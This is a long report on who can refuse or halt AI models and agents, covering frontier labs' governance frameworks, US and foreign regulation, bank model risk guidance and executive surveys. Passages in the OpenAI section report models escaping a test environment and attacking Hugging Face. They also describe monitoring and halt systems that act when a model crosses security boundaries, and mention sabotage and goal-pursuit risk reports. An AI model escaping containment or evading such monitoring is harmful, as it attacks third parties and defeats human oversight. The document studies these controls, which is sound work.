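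OpenAI may also relax its safeguard requirements if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. The chief executive makes the final decision on whether OpenAI has met these conditions.

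In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. It says that if the remaining risk is too high, "the model is not deployed" until further measures reduce it. That sentence doesn't name who decides. The document instead refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive decides. Legal responsibility rests with OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law and with OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees risk for European purposes.

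The *Preparedness Framework* covers a significant agent intended only for staff if the agent represents a substantial advance in capability. If an OpenAI team connected an existing model to the company's payroll, the advisory group would probably never see the project, because the model would be no more capable than before. A mistake could still be expensive, and OpenAI would have to rely on its ordinary security rules to catch it. The newer framework covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model will get around the mechanisms for overseeing it.

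Under a procedure Anthropic adopted in 2024 but no longer uses, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, together judged whether a model was safely below a danger threshold and settled questions about its deployment. The version of the policy current in May 2025 also let staff report breaches to that officer anonymously. Requiring a second person's agreement gives some protection against a hasty decision by the chief executive, but less if the chief executive can replace that person.

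Version 3.0, of February 2026, rewrote the policy around published safety goals and "Risk Reports" on Anthropic's deployed models. Two months later, version 3.2 gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its board. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers and expect regular briefings. It cannot use these powers to refuse a launch, but Anthropic might still listen to its objections because it can change the board and now has better information.

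A lot also depends on who judges whether a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level at which the policy required a detailed argument about the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. A less cautious company could have used the same uncertainty to decide that the requirement didn't apply and write nothing, without having to overrule anyone.

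Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level may go on general release only after a committee, described as the appropriate governance body, finds its written safety case adequate. The September 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A committee is harder for one executive to override than an adviser, but the framework lets Google choose which body is appropriate. If a model poses a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety, the company aims to inform governments, but the framework doesn't make this a duty.

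### OpenAI's board committee

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has a board committee with explicit power to block a release. The committee has that power partly because of conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set for not challenging the company's October 2025 restructuring. The restructuring converted OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which remained under the control of OpenAI's nonprofit.

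Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's terms for OpenAI's recapitalization. The nonprofit appoints and removes the directors of the business. The nonprofit's board keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can require safety measures, including halting a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who did not sit on the business's board. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

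California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, considers this rule the most important of the 20 concessions the two states obtained, because it stops directors from weighing stockholders' financial interests. California in effect told the directors to act as though they had no share of the gain, which is an unusual answer to the incentive problem. Directors who obeyed completely might refuse too much, but the mission includes the benefits of AI as well as its dangers, so they still have reasons to approve a useful model.

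The committee's veto explicitly covers releases, but its power over a model that only OpenAI's employees use is less clear. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes the committee's broader authority as "to oversee and review" safety and security processes and practices, which is weaker than a right to stop them. The *Preparedness Framework*, however, allows the full board to reverse a decision or order a different course, and its procedure covers some internal agents.

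The committee also depends on the people it supervises for most of what it knows. It can demand reports from OpenAI's leadership, but it has to know what to ask for. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", as there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was a fair criticism of the record up to October 2025, although a board can change a launch privately and leave no public trace. The new conditions make it easier for the committee to justify intervening, but they can't make a part-time committee confident enough to halt a product that thousands of employees have been working towards.

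### Stopping a model during development

OpenAI's rules on halting models became much more specific in the summer of 2026. In July, its models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in an upcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

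Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models meant for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. The announcement also said that automated monitoring alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

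Unlike the retailer's on-call engineer, OpenAI's staff have clear authority to stop the system without first proving that something is wrong. If they are still arguing after half an hour, the rule is to pause.

OpenAI has since built a way to carry out such a decision quickly. *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and that also stops models if the system itself fails. Reaching that decision can take much longer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning, and the teams then have 30 minutes to decide, so a model could run for about an hour even if everyone meets their targets. That is fast by most companies' standards, but it is a long time if the agent is copying data to the outside world.

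The rule could also weaken under pressure. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, so narrowing it will always save computing power. The August announcement also doesn't specify who can restart a paused run. If a research director can do so alone, the power to pause is weaker than it appears.

The written framework fell behind these events. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On August 18, 2026, the company still described the revision as future work. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said a framework to codify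 this was in preparation. OpenAI was still being careful, and slowed down at considerable sacrifice, but the delay in updating the framework left employees relying on announcements and new internal instructions when a settled rule would have been most useful.

### What governments can check or stop

Companies write these procedures themselves, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own safety framework. A November 2026 article in The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, summarizes SB 53's main duties as publishing a safety framework, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents within 15 days. A large developer's framework must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must also send the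 state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

SB 53 lets the company choose who decides. If OpenAI's chief executive judged the risk of a release acceptable and went ahead against the advisory group's unanimous recommendation, OpenAI would probably still have complied with its framework, which gives the chief executive that power. An objector could make more use of the law if the company skipped the assessment or lied about it.

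In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. The final law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and, according to The Paypers, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so publicity may deter it more than the fine.

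Illinois is the first state to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier AI developers. The audits will begin in 2028 under SB 315, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 article *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor can report that a company ignored its own procedure, but the company still decides whether to deploy.

Three proposals in Congress would go much further, as Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

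Evaluators inside a company could see a problem while there was still time to refuse the launch, and their careers would not depend on it going ahead. Over the years, though, they might come to depend on the company for information, goodwill or their next job. They would also need someone in government willing to act on their findings. None of the three proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed it.

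The federal government can already stop a model without any of these bills. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* recounts what happened that summer. A June executive order had called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

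For 19 days, an outside authority halted two models that Anthropic had chosen to deploy. An Anthropic customer, such as a retailer whose refund agent ran on one of them, would have had to switch to another model or go without the agent, whatever its CISO and head of customer service thought of it. After June 2026, it would be sensible for organizations to list the Commerce Department among those who can stop their customer service software, though few would think to do so.

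The administration's power to block models is strong and hard to predict. An authorizing official works from a file and a known procedure, but The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A company that doesn't know what would lead to a refusal can't easily prepare evidence against one, and the public can't tell whether the government is stopping the most dangerous models.

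### Rules on paper and decisions in practice

A dispute about OpenAI shows that who assesses risks can change while the written procedure stays the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff handle the risks by subject.

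Whichever description is fairer, the reorganization didn't require changing the rule that the advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides. It would instead affect the reports the group reads. If separate teams now write about cyber and biological risks and nobody is responsible for how the two interact, the group may approve something that a single team would have questioned. But the reports may get better if answering to one head of safety improves coordination.

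Companies can also change their rules to fit their practice. In a 2024 review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month limit. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and it extended the limit to six months. The delay did no obvious harm, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it. But a deadline that the company extends after missing it isn't much help to a safety researcher who wants to delay a launch until the tests are done.

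The best evidence would be a record of each time someone recommended against deployment and what happened next. OpenAI's framework requires the company to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the group's recommendations. The company's public reports explain major deployments that went ahead, so outsiders learn very little about models the group held back or advice the chief executive rejected. Departing staff have described a few such cases. From 2028, the Illinois auditors might be able to report more, if the companies let them read the recommendations as well as the rules.

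## Bank model risk management as a precedent

Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a credit card, value bonds and estimate how much they might lose on a bad day. US regulators have told banks how to check these models since 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models. The OCC added guidance on testing models in 2000. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued much broader guidance, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It gave banks' risk staff what is probably the oldest formal veto over models in any industry.

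The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Models can harm a bank when they contain errors, or when people use sound models for the wrong purpose. Model risk management is the rules banks use to test, approve, limit and monitor models to prevent both problems.

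### How a bank was supposed to refuse a model

A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the 2011 text in 2017 with small changes. Suppose a bank's credit card division wants a new model to predict which applicants won't repay. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets out what the bank should do.

The card division would be the model owner, accountable for the model's use and performance. It would have to submit the model for validation and approval, and report any later changes. Like the retailer's head of customer service, the division would answer for something it badly wanted.

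People with no stake in the answer would then validate the model. They would check whether its design made sense, including whether all the data came from years when few people lost their jobs. After launch, they would check that the division was using the model as intended and compare its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 3% of new cardholders would default and 5% did, the bank would have to find out why.

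If the validators found serious flaws, the bank was supposed to forbid use of the model, or allow it only under "very tight constraints", until someone fixed the flaws. For example, the bank might let the card division use it only for credit limits below $1,000. If nobody could fix the flaws, the bank was supposed to reject the model.

The guidance gave the veto to the staff who controlled model risk, whether individuals or a committee: "Control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models". Validators had explicit authority to challenge the developers and to take their findings to more senior people, but they did not necessarily hold the veto themselves.

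The regulators knew that formal authority might not be enough, so they also asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical review that gets models changed. They said it depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

Incentives for validators are hard to set because a validator with no stake in a model gains nothing from approving it and loses nothing if it fails, so they may not care much either way. The guidance suggested tying validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their validations. Giving them a share of the loss instead would make them reject too many models.

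Competence means knowing enough to criticize the model, knowledge that Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior lacks. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organization and support from senior management. A bank could show that influence by pointing to a pattern of cases in which validation changed a model or its use.

This is close to the measure Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer for AI. It is a good measure, though validators could inflate the count by demanding trivial changes. A low count could also mean the developers were careful.

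The regulators expected less from model users' complaints, because users tend to object when a model hurts their results and say nothing when it helps them.

Control staff could let the card division start using its model before validation was complete, but only temporarily. The bank was supposed to have other controls on these exceptions, such as a deadline for validation and limits on the model's use in the meantime.

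The bank also had to keep an inventory of its models, because control staff can't restrict a model they don't know about. The inventory listed each model's purpose, any restrictions, exceptions to policy, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validation. Somebody had to maintain this list for the whole bank, even if each division kept its own.

Internal auditors checked whether the model inventory was complete, whether validations happened on time and whether the bank had a working process for limiting the use of models. They also judged whether the validators had enough standing in the bank. They did not repeat the validation themselves, and they reported their findings to the board.

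Finally, the bank had to review each approved model at least once a year and validate it again after any material change. By contrast, the model, instructions and tools of the retailer's refund agent could have changed without anyone reviewing the agent again.

The 2011 guidance was not law, but examiners could criticize a bank that fell short of it. Banks take such criticism seriously because supervisors can issue formal orders against those that ignore it.

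### The London Whale

Less than ten months after the regulators issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase, then the largest US bank, approved a model that contributed to losses of more than $6 billion. The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published in March 2013.

The bank's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios, run from London, held credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. In the first three months of 2012, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. Traders at other firms called Bruno Iksil, who placed the trades, the London Whale.

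JPMorgan measured risk partly by value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day, leaving aside the worst days. In January the investment office's trades pushed the whole bank above its value-at-risk limit of $125 million for four days in a row. The office could have sold some of its positions, but chief executive Jamie Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer instead approved a temporary limit of $140 million. According to the request for approval, the office would soon have an improved model that would reduce its value-at-risk by 44%.

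A mathematician in the investment office had built the new model, and the bank's Model Review Group had to approve it. The office pressed the group to hurry. The group approved the model at the end of January, and the office's measured value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million without the office selling anything. Its traders kept buying.

JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that staff copied data between them by hand. One formula, meant to measure how much a rate had moved, also wrongly divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct answer was 10 divided by 105, or about 9.5%. The spreadsheet divided 10 by 210 and got about 4.8%, so the market looked half as volatile as it was.

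The reviewers had noticed the manual spreadsheets but approved the model with a plan for the investment office to automate the process, and nobody checked whether it did. The task force found some evidence that the pressure had sped up the review and may have made the group more willing to overlook such problems.

The office also exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April, according to the Senate report. In February, another of the bank's measures projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a risk manager in the investment office dismissed the figure as "garbage".

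On March 23 the head of the office, Ina Drew, ordered the traders to stop trading, but about nine-tenths of the losses came afterwards. The portfolio had lost about $700 million by the end of that month. By the end of the year it had lost at least $6.2 billion, because the positions were too large to sell quickly and kept losing value.

JPMorgan went back to the old model in May. It then corrected the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. In 2013 it paid American and British regulators a little over $1 billion in penalties.

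JPMorgan formally had most of what SR 11-7 asked for: a separate group to review models, limits on risk, and risk officers to monitor them. But the people using the new model benefited from its errors, so they had little reason to look for any. The reviewers were competent enough to see that the spreadsheets were a problem, but they lacked the influence, or perhaps the determination, to make the office fix them first. Their conditional approval could have worked as a veto only if someone had enforced the condition.

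Refusing the model might not have prevented the loss. Under the old model, the office would probably have stayed over its limit and had to sell positions or ask for another increase, and Dimon had already approved one. The OCC also had a chance to intervene when JPMorgan disclosed the breach and the new model to it in January, but it questioned neither at the time.

The Whale is also a single disaster, and statistical studies of bank risk officers are better evidence of whether such gatekeepers usually help.

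### What the regulators changed in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is less than half as long. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the same text to national banks and withdraws the handbook that OCC examiners had used to inspect models.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
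| Effective challenge | Needs incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, independence, and the standing and influence "to effect any change" |
| Authority to restrict a model | Control staff should have it | No equivalent sentence |
| Seriously flawed model | Forbid or tightly constrain it; reject it if the flaws are too severe | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it |
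| Use before validation | Temporary exceptions, with controls such as deadlines and limits on use | Possible for reasons such as "an urgent business need", with attention to limitations and suitable controls |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Who answers for the model | A model owner, generally in the business unit | Whoever the bank makes responsible for each activity |
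| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models; the FDIC's version mainly those above $1 billion in assets | Mainly those above $30 billion |
| Ignoring the guidance | No promise of leniency | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The missing sentence about authority matters because influence is hard to verify, even though someone with the influence to make any change can presumably stop a model. A bank can write authority into a job description, and an examiner can check that it is there. Many large banks wrote it into their policies after 2011 and will probably leave it there for now. That authority is more vulnerable the next time a bank reorganizes, because a risk officer who wants to keep the veto can no longer cite a sentence from the regulators.

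The exception for urgent business need is more worrying. Under the 2011 text, control staff granted exceptions and the bank was supposed to limit them. The new text doesn't specify who decides that a need is urgent or when the validation must be finished. Under the new text, the bank should pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell relevant people about them and decide on controls, such as limiting the model's use. JPMorgan's investment office could have described its need as urgent in January 2012, because the whole bank was over its limit.

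Under the new guidance, an examiner can't criticize a bank just for departing from the text, even if the bank has no independent validation. A footnote allows supervisors to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. That is a higher standard, and the bank may already have lost money by the time an examiner can meet it.

The change is defensible because a rule that applies with similar force to every model can fill validators' time with trivial ones. In 2025 the OCC had already told small banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. The new text lets a bank do little more than list and monitor models it considers immaterial. If the bank uses the time saved to examine its most dangerous models properly, its reviewers could gain real authority even as they lose some formal authority, but they would lose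 both if the bank cut the number of reviewers instead.

Critics think the regulators have gone too far in relaxing oversight, and not only on models. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies in October 2026 to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. The senator was concerned that these policies would obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

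### A footnote about agents

In a footnote, the regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators also told banks there to use their own risk management and governance practices to decide what controls such systems need. Banks therefore still have to govern their agents, but a risk officer can't rely on SR 26-2 to refuse one.

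The exclusion probably changed less than it seems. Even the 2011 definition covered only methods that produce quantitative estimates, and an agent that issues a refund produces a payment rather than an estimate. The definition may have covered a model inside the agent that estimates the chance of fraud. SR 26-2 still applies to such a model if it uses traditional statistics or non-generative AI, so a bank could validate the fraud model carefully but review the agent that acts on its score however the bank chooses.

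Some commentators have warned banks not to read the footnote as permission. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still face the risks of AI even if it is developing too fast for regulators to write definitive guidance. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* suggests that banks test whether they can name, without making a phone call first, the person accountable for every agent in their critical processes ("not the committee, not the function, the human"). The 2011 guidance would have made this easier, because its inventory listed the people responsible for each model.

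### What examiners are asking

Examiners have been asking banks about agents anyway. *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report carried by The Daily Record in June 2026, cited three unnamed people familiar with the discussions. It reported that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk work such as lending and checking customers against sanctions lists. Examiners also asked whether banks had "kill switches" to shut systems down, who had the authority to intervene, and what a bank would do if a supplier's system were breached.

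Those are good questions, including the one about authority, which the retailer's on-call engineer couldn't answer. But the examiners were gathering information and had not yet told banks what the right answers were. A bank that admitted it had no kill switch would have made a poor impression, but it would not have broken any rule about agents.

By October, the questions had broadened. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators were asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, whether they used agents in cyber defence and whether they deployed Chinese technology.

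In April the OCC had also promised a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Regulators use such requests to collect comments before deciding whether to write rules. The request does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The agencies have an open consultation on a related subject, the risks of relying on outside suppliers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

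On November 4, the OCC (2026) published something more immediately useful, a framework for its examiners to assess what it calls "super intelligence", a term it took from an executive order and uses for ordinary AI as well as more powerful systems. The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC suggests classifying a system by what could go wrong and how much power the bank has given it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can make payments may therefore need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

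This is a better starting point for agents than the definition of a model. It would put the retailer's refund agent in a higher tier than a much cleverer chatbot with no access to money.

The framework also brings back some of the language about authority. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes people who monitor an agent as having "authority and practical ability to intervene". Banks may also give someone the authority to approve a system at important stages of its life, and may test in advance how they would suspend it. An examiner can ask who has the power to suspend an agent, but the framework creates no requirements for banks, including any requirement that someone hold that power.

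Harker (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. That may be right where a bank's managers want to cooperate. But a reluctant bank could point out that the most specific texts available are a nonbinding framework and a guidance document that excludes agents.

State officials have been moving in the other direction. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). This material matters most for small banks, since nearly all of them fall below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2. The same month, state attorneys general urged Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach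 of leaving AI agents out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has kept its rules broader. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. *Agent Risk Management*, by the blogger quintona, lists the statement's five principles: identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. The statement is explicitly relevant to AI used in modelling, though it was not written for agents.

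SS1/23 would help someone trying to refuse an agent in two ways. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative outputs, so a system that recommends an action in words is not automatically excluded. It also requires each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for its model risk framework, so an objector knows whom to approach. Separately, the statement tells banks to consider restricting a model when validation finds significant deficiencies, which is close to what the US regulators removed.

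Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, published a new version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It explicitly covers AI and machine learning and applies to insurers as well as banks, but it does not take effect until May 1, 2027. A risk officer at a Canadian bank can already use it to argue against deploying an agent shortly before that date, because the bank may have to reassess the agent once the guideline takes effect.

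In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions that explicitly include AI agents. The guidelines would require institutions to keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess how much harm each could do. US regulators left agents out of their guidance because the technology was new, whereas Singapore saw that newness as a reason to provide guidance.

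None of the three countries seems to make a risk officer's refusal final. A bank's chief executive or board can overrule it, though in Britain the responsible senior manager may have to explain the decision to the regulator.

### Where agents are like models, and where they aren't

Much of the 2011 system would transfer well to agents because it doesn't depend on their being statistical models. The retailer could keep a list of all its agents, review each one every year and after any material change, and record how often those reviews led to changes. It could also require someone other than the developer to test its refund agent.

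The advice on suppliers may be more useful now than in 2011. Banks were supposed to validate their own use of a purchased model, even if the supplier kept its workings secret, and to plan for losing access to it. A company that followed this advice would have been better prepared when Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026.

The workload need not be prohibitive either. The average company in the IBM survey expects to run 1,661 agents. Five people who each complete 30 reviews a month could check all of them once a year. If each agent changes materially once a quarter and needs a new review each time, the company would need about 19 people. A large bank could afford that, but most retailers would have to limit full reviews to their most dangerous agents.

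The comparison is weaker for what happens after a mistake. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports a speech in which Michael Hsu, then head of the OCC, compared banks' adoption of AI with the history of electronic trading. The technology first informs human decisions, then assists people as they act, and finally acts as an agent. Hsu recommended clear controls between these stages.

SR 11-7 mostly concerned the first stage, in which a model produces an estimate. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model underestimated the risk, but people made the trades. For months, they could have questioned the estimate, compared it with the other warnings and reduced their positions, but they didn't. If an agent trades by itself, people might have only a few seconds to do so.

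Agents are also harder to test than credit models. A lender can check a credit model by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. An agent that handles complaints has no equally simple score, because it can refund the right customer for the wrong reason or do something harmful only after an unusual series of requests. Even if it performs well on average over 10,000 refunds, a customer could still persuade it to empty the account in a single conversation.

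Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should worry if its staff often override a model, because the model probably needs fixing. With an agent, the bank should also worry if staff rarely override it, because that may be the sign IMDA describes of reviewers who have stopped reading.

The other big difference is that bank examiners check the veto from outside. They can ask to see the inventory, the validation reports and the models that control staff rejected. A retailer that copied the 2011 guidance word for word would have no examiner, so its board would have to ask for these records itself. At JPMorgan, neither the board nor the regulator found the spreadsheet error in time.

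## Surveys of who decides

Most companies have no bank examiner to ask them who can refuse an AI agent, so the broadest evidence about them comes from surveys. These surveys measure different things, though people often quote them as if they were equivalent. At a single company, the chief executive may have the final say on AI spending, the CIO may take the blame when an agent fails, and neither may know how to switch it off. No survey seems to have asked both who can block an agent and how often that person has done it.

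### Who has the final say

*Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (EY, 2026) reports the closest thing to a direct survey question about vetoes. Atomik Research ran the online poll for EY, a consulting firm, between January 30 and February 17, 2026. The respondents were 500 US leaders at technology companies with at least 5,000 employees, all directors or more senior. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders had "full independent authority" to halt important or revenue-generating AI projects that failed the company's safety and ethical guardrails. Another 42% said halting such a project would require the board or the chief executive.

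An eight-point gap among 500 respondents could easily be chance, so the safest reading is that large technology companies are about evenly split. Even 50% is surprisingly high, given that the advisory group at OpenAI, for example, can't delay a launch.

The wording of EY's question may explain some of this. It covers projects that fail the guardrails, so somebody has already decided that they failed. If the retailer's head of customer service judges whether her own refund agent passes, a governance leader with full authority over failed projects may never have one to halt. Most respondents were also probably describing someone else's power, and a vice president can sincerely believe that the governance leader could refuse a project without ever having seen it happen.

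The same respondents said that 52% of department-level AI initiatives run without formal approval or oversight, so people with the authority to stop a project may be unable to use it because they don't know the project exists.

EY also defines "autonomous AI" oddly, as systems that can perform any intellectual task at least as well as a human. An agent that issues refunds does not need to meet that standard. The question about halting projects covers AI projects in general, so the definition may not have affected the answers, but the answers aren't specifically about agents.

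*Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), by the research and advisory firm Verdantix, draws on interviews the firm published in August with 306 senior leaders responsible for their companies' AI strategies. The chief executive makes the final decision on major AI investments at 40% of organizations, and the CIO or head of IT does at 23%. About 48% of respondents have a chief AI officer, but only 4% name that officer as the final decision-maker. The chief AI officer therefore makes the final decision on these investments at no more than about one in 12 of the companies that have one.

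A person who can refuse funding can stop an expensive agent, but a chief executive who approves $20 million for AI may never hear about the refund agent that some of the money pays for. The 40% figure therefore doesn't measure how often chief executives decide whether a particular agent goes live.

Verdantix doubts that chief executives are always equipped to judge whether an AI investment will work across a large company, and would move the decision closer to the CIO. It names chief technology officers, finance chiefs and AI committees as the main influences on the decision. If the chief executive usually approves what these advisers recommend, they hold what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. To find out, Verdantix would have to ask how often the chief executive rejects their recommendations.

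HiddenLayer (2026), which sells software for protecting AI systems, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and published the results in March. Of those surveyed, 73% reported internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. In the previous year's survey, 76% reported an ongoing internal debate about which teams should control AI security. The figures are too close, and the wording too different, to show a trend.

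Neither number measures who can refuse an agent. Two departments might disagree about who should own or pay for the monitoring software while agreeing that the CISO can block a launch. Still, a refusal is harder to enforce when nobody has settled who runs the controls.

### Who takes the blame

ISACA, the professional association behind the earlier shutdown figures, asked people working in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 28% named the board or executives, 18% the CIO or CTO, and 13% the CISO, while one in five didn't know.

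The answers differ by region. ISACA surveyed 681 people in Europe between February 6 and 22, and 38% named the board or an executive. In Oceania about half did, according to KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find*. If a multinational company assumes everyone knows who is accountable, its Sydney and London offices may have different people in mind.

IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) reports the largest survey about agents in the sense used here. It defines an agent as a system that can carry out "multi-step actions with limited human intervention". IBM and Oxford Economics, a research firm, surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries and regions between January and April 2026. The executives' organizations had about 33,500 employees on average.

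Other answers in the survey suggest how two-thirds of these executives became accountable for systems they didn't fully control. More than two-thirds of CIOs and chief technology officers said business units bypass IT to adopt AI, and 70% said teams deploy technology faster than IT can track it. In the refund example, the head of customer service would start the agent herself, and the CIO would find out only after an incident.

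But it's easy to agree that one doesn't have full control. A CIO could agree with the statement because they can't see inside one supplier's model or because their colleagues ignore every rule. It may be more surprising that a third of the executives didn't agree.

Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* reports that 96% of CISOs say they are responsible for AI governance and risk management. Splunk, a security software vendor owned by Cisco, had Oxford Economics survey 650 CISOs in nine countries in July and August 2025. The survey is older than the others here, and only 6% of the CISOs were using agents in their own security work at the time.

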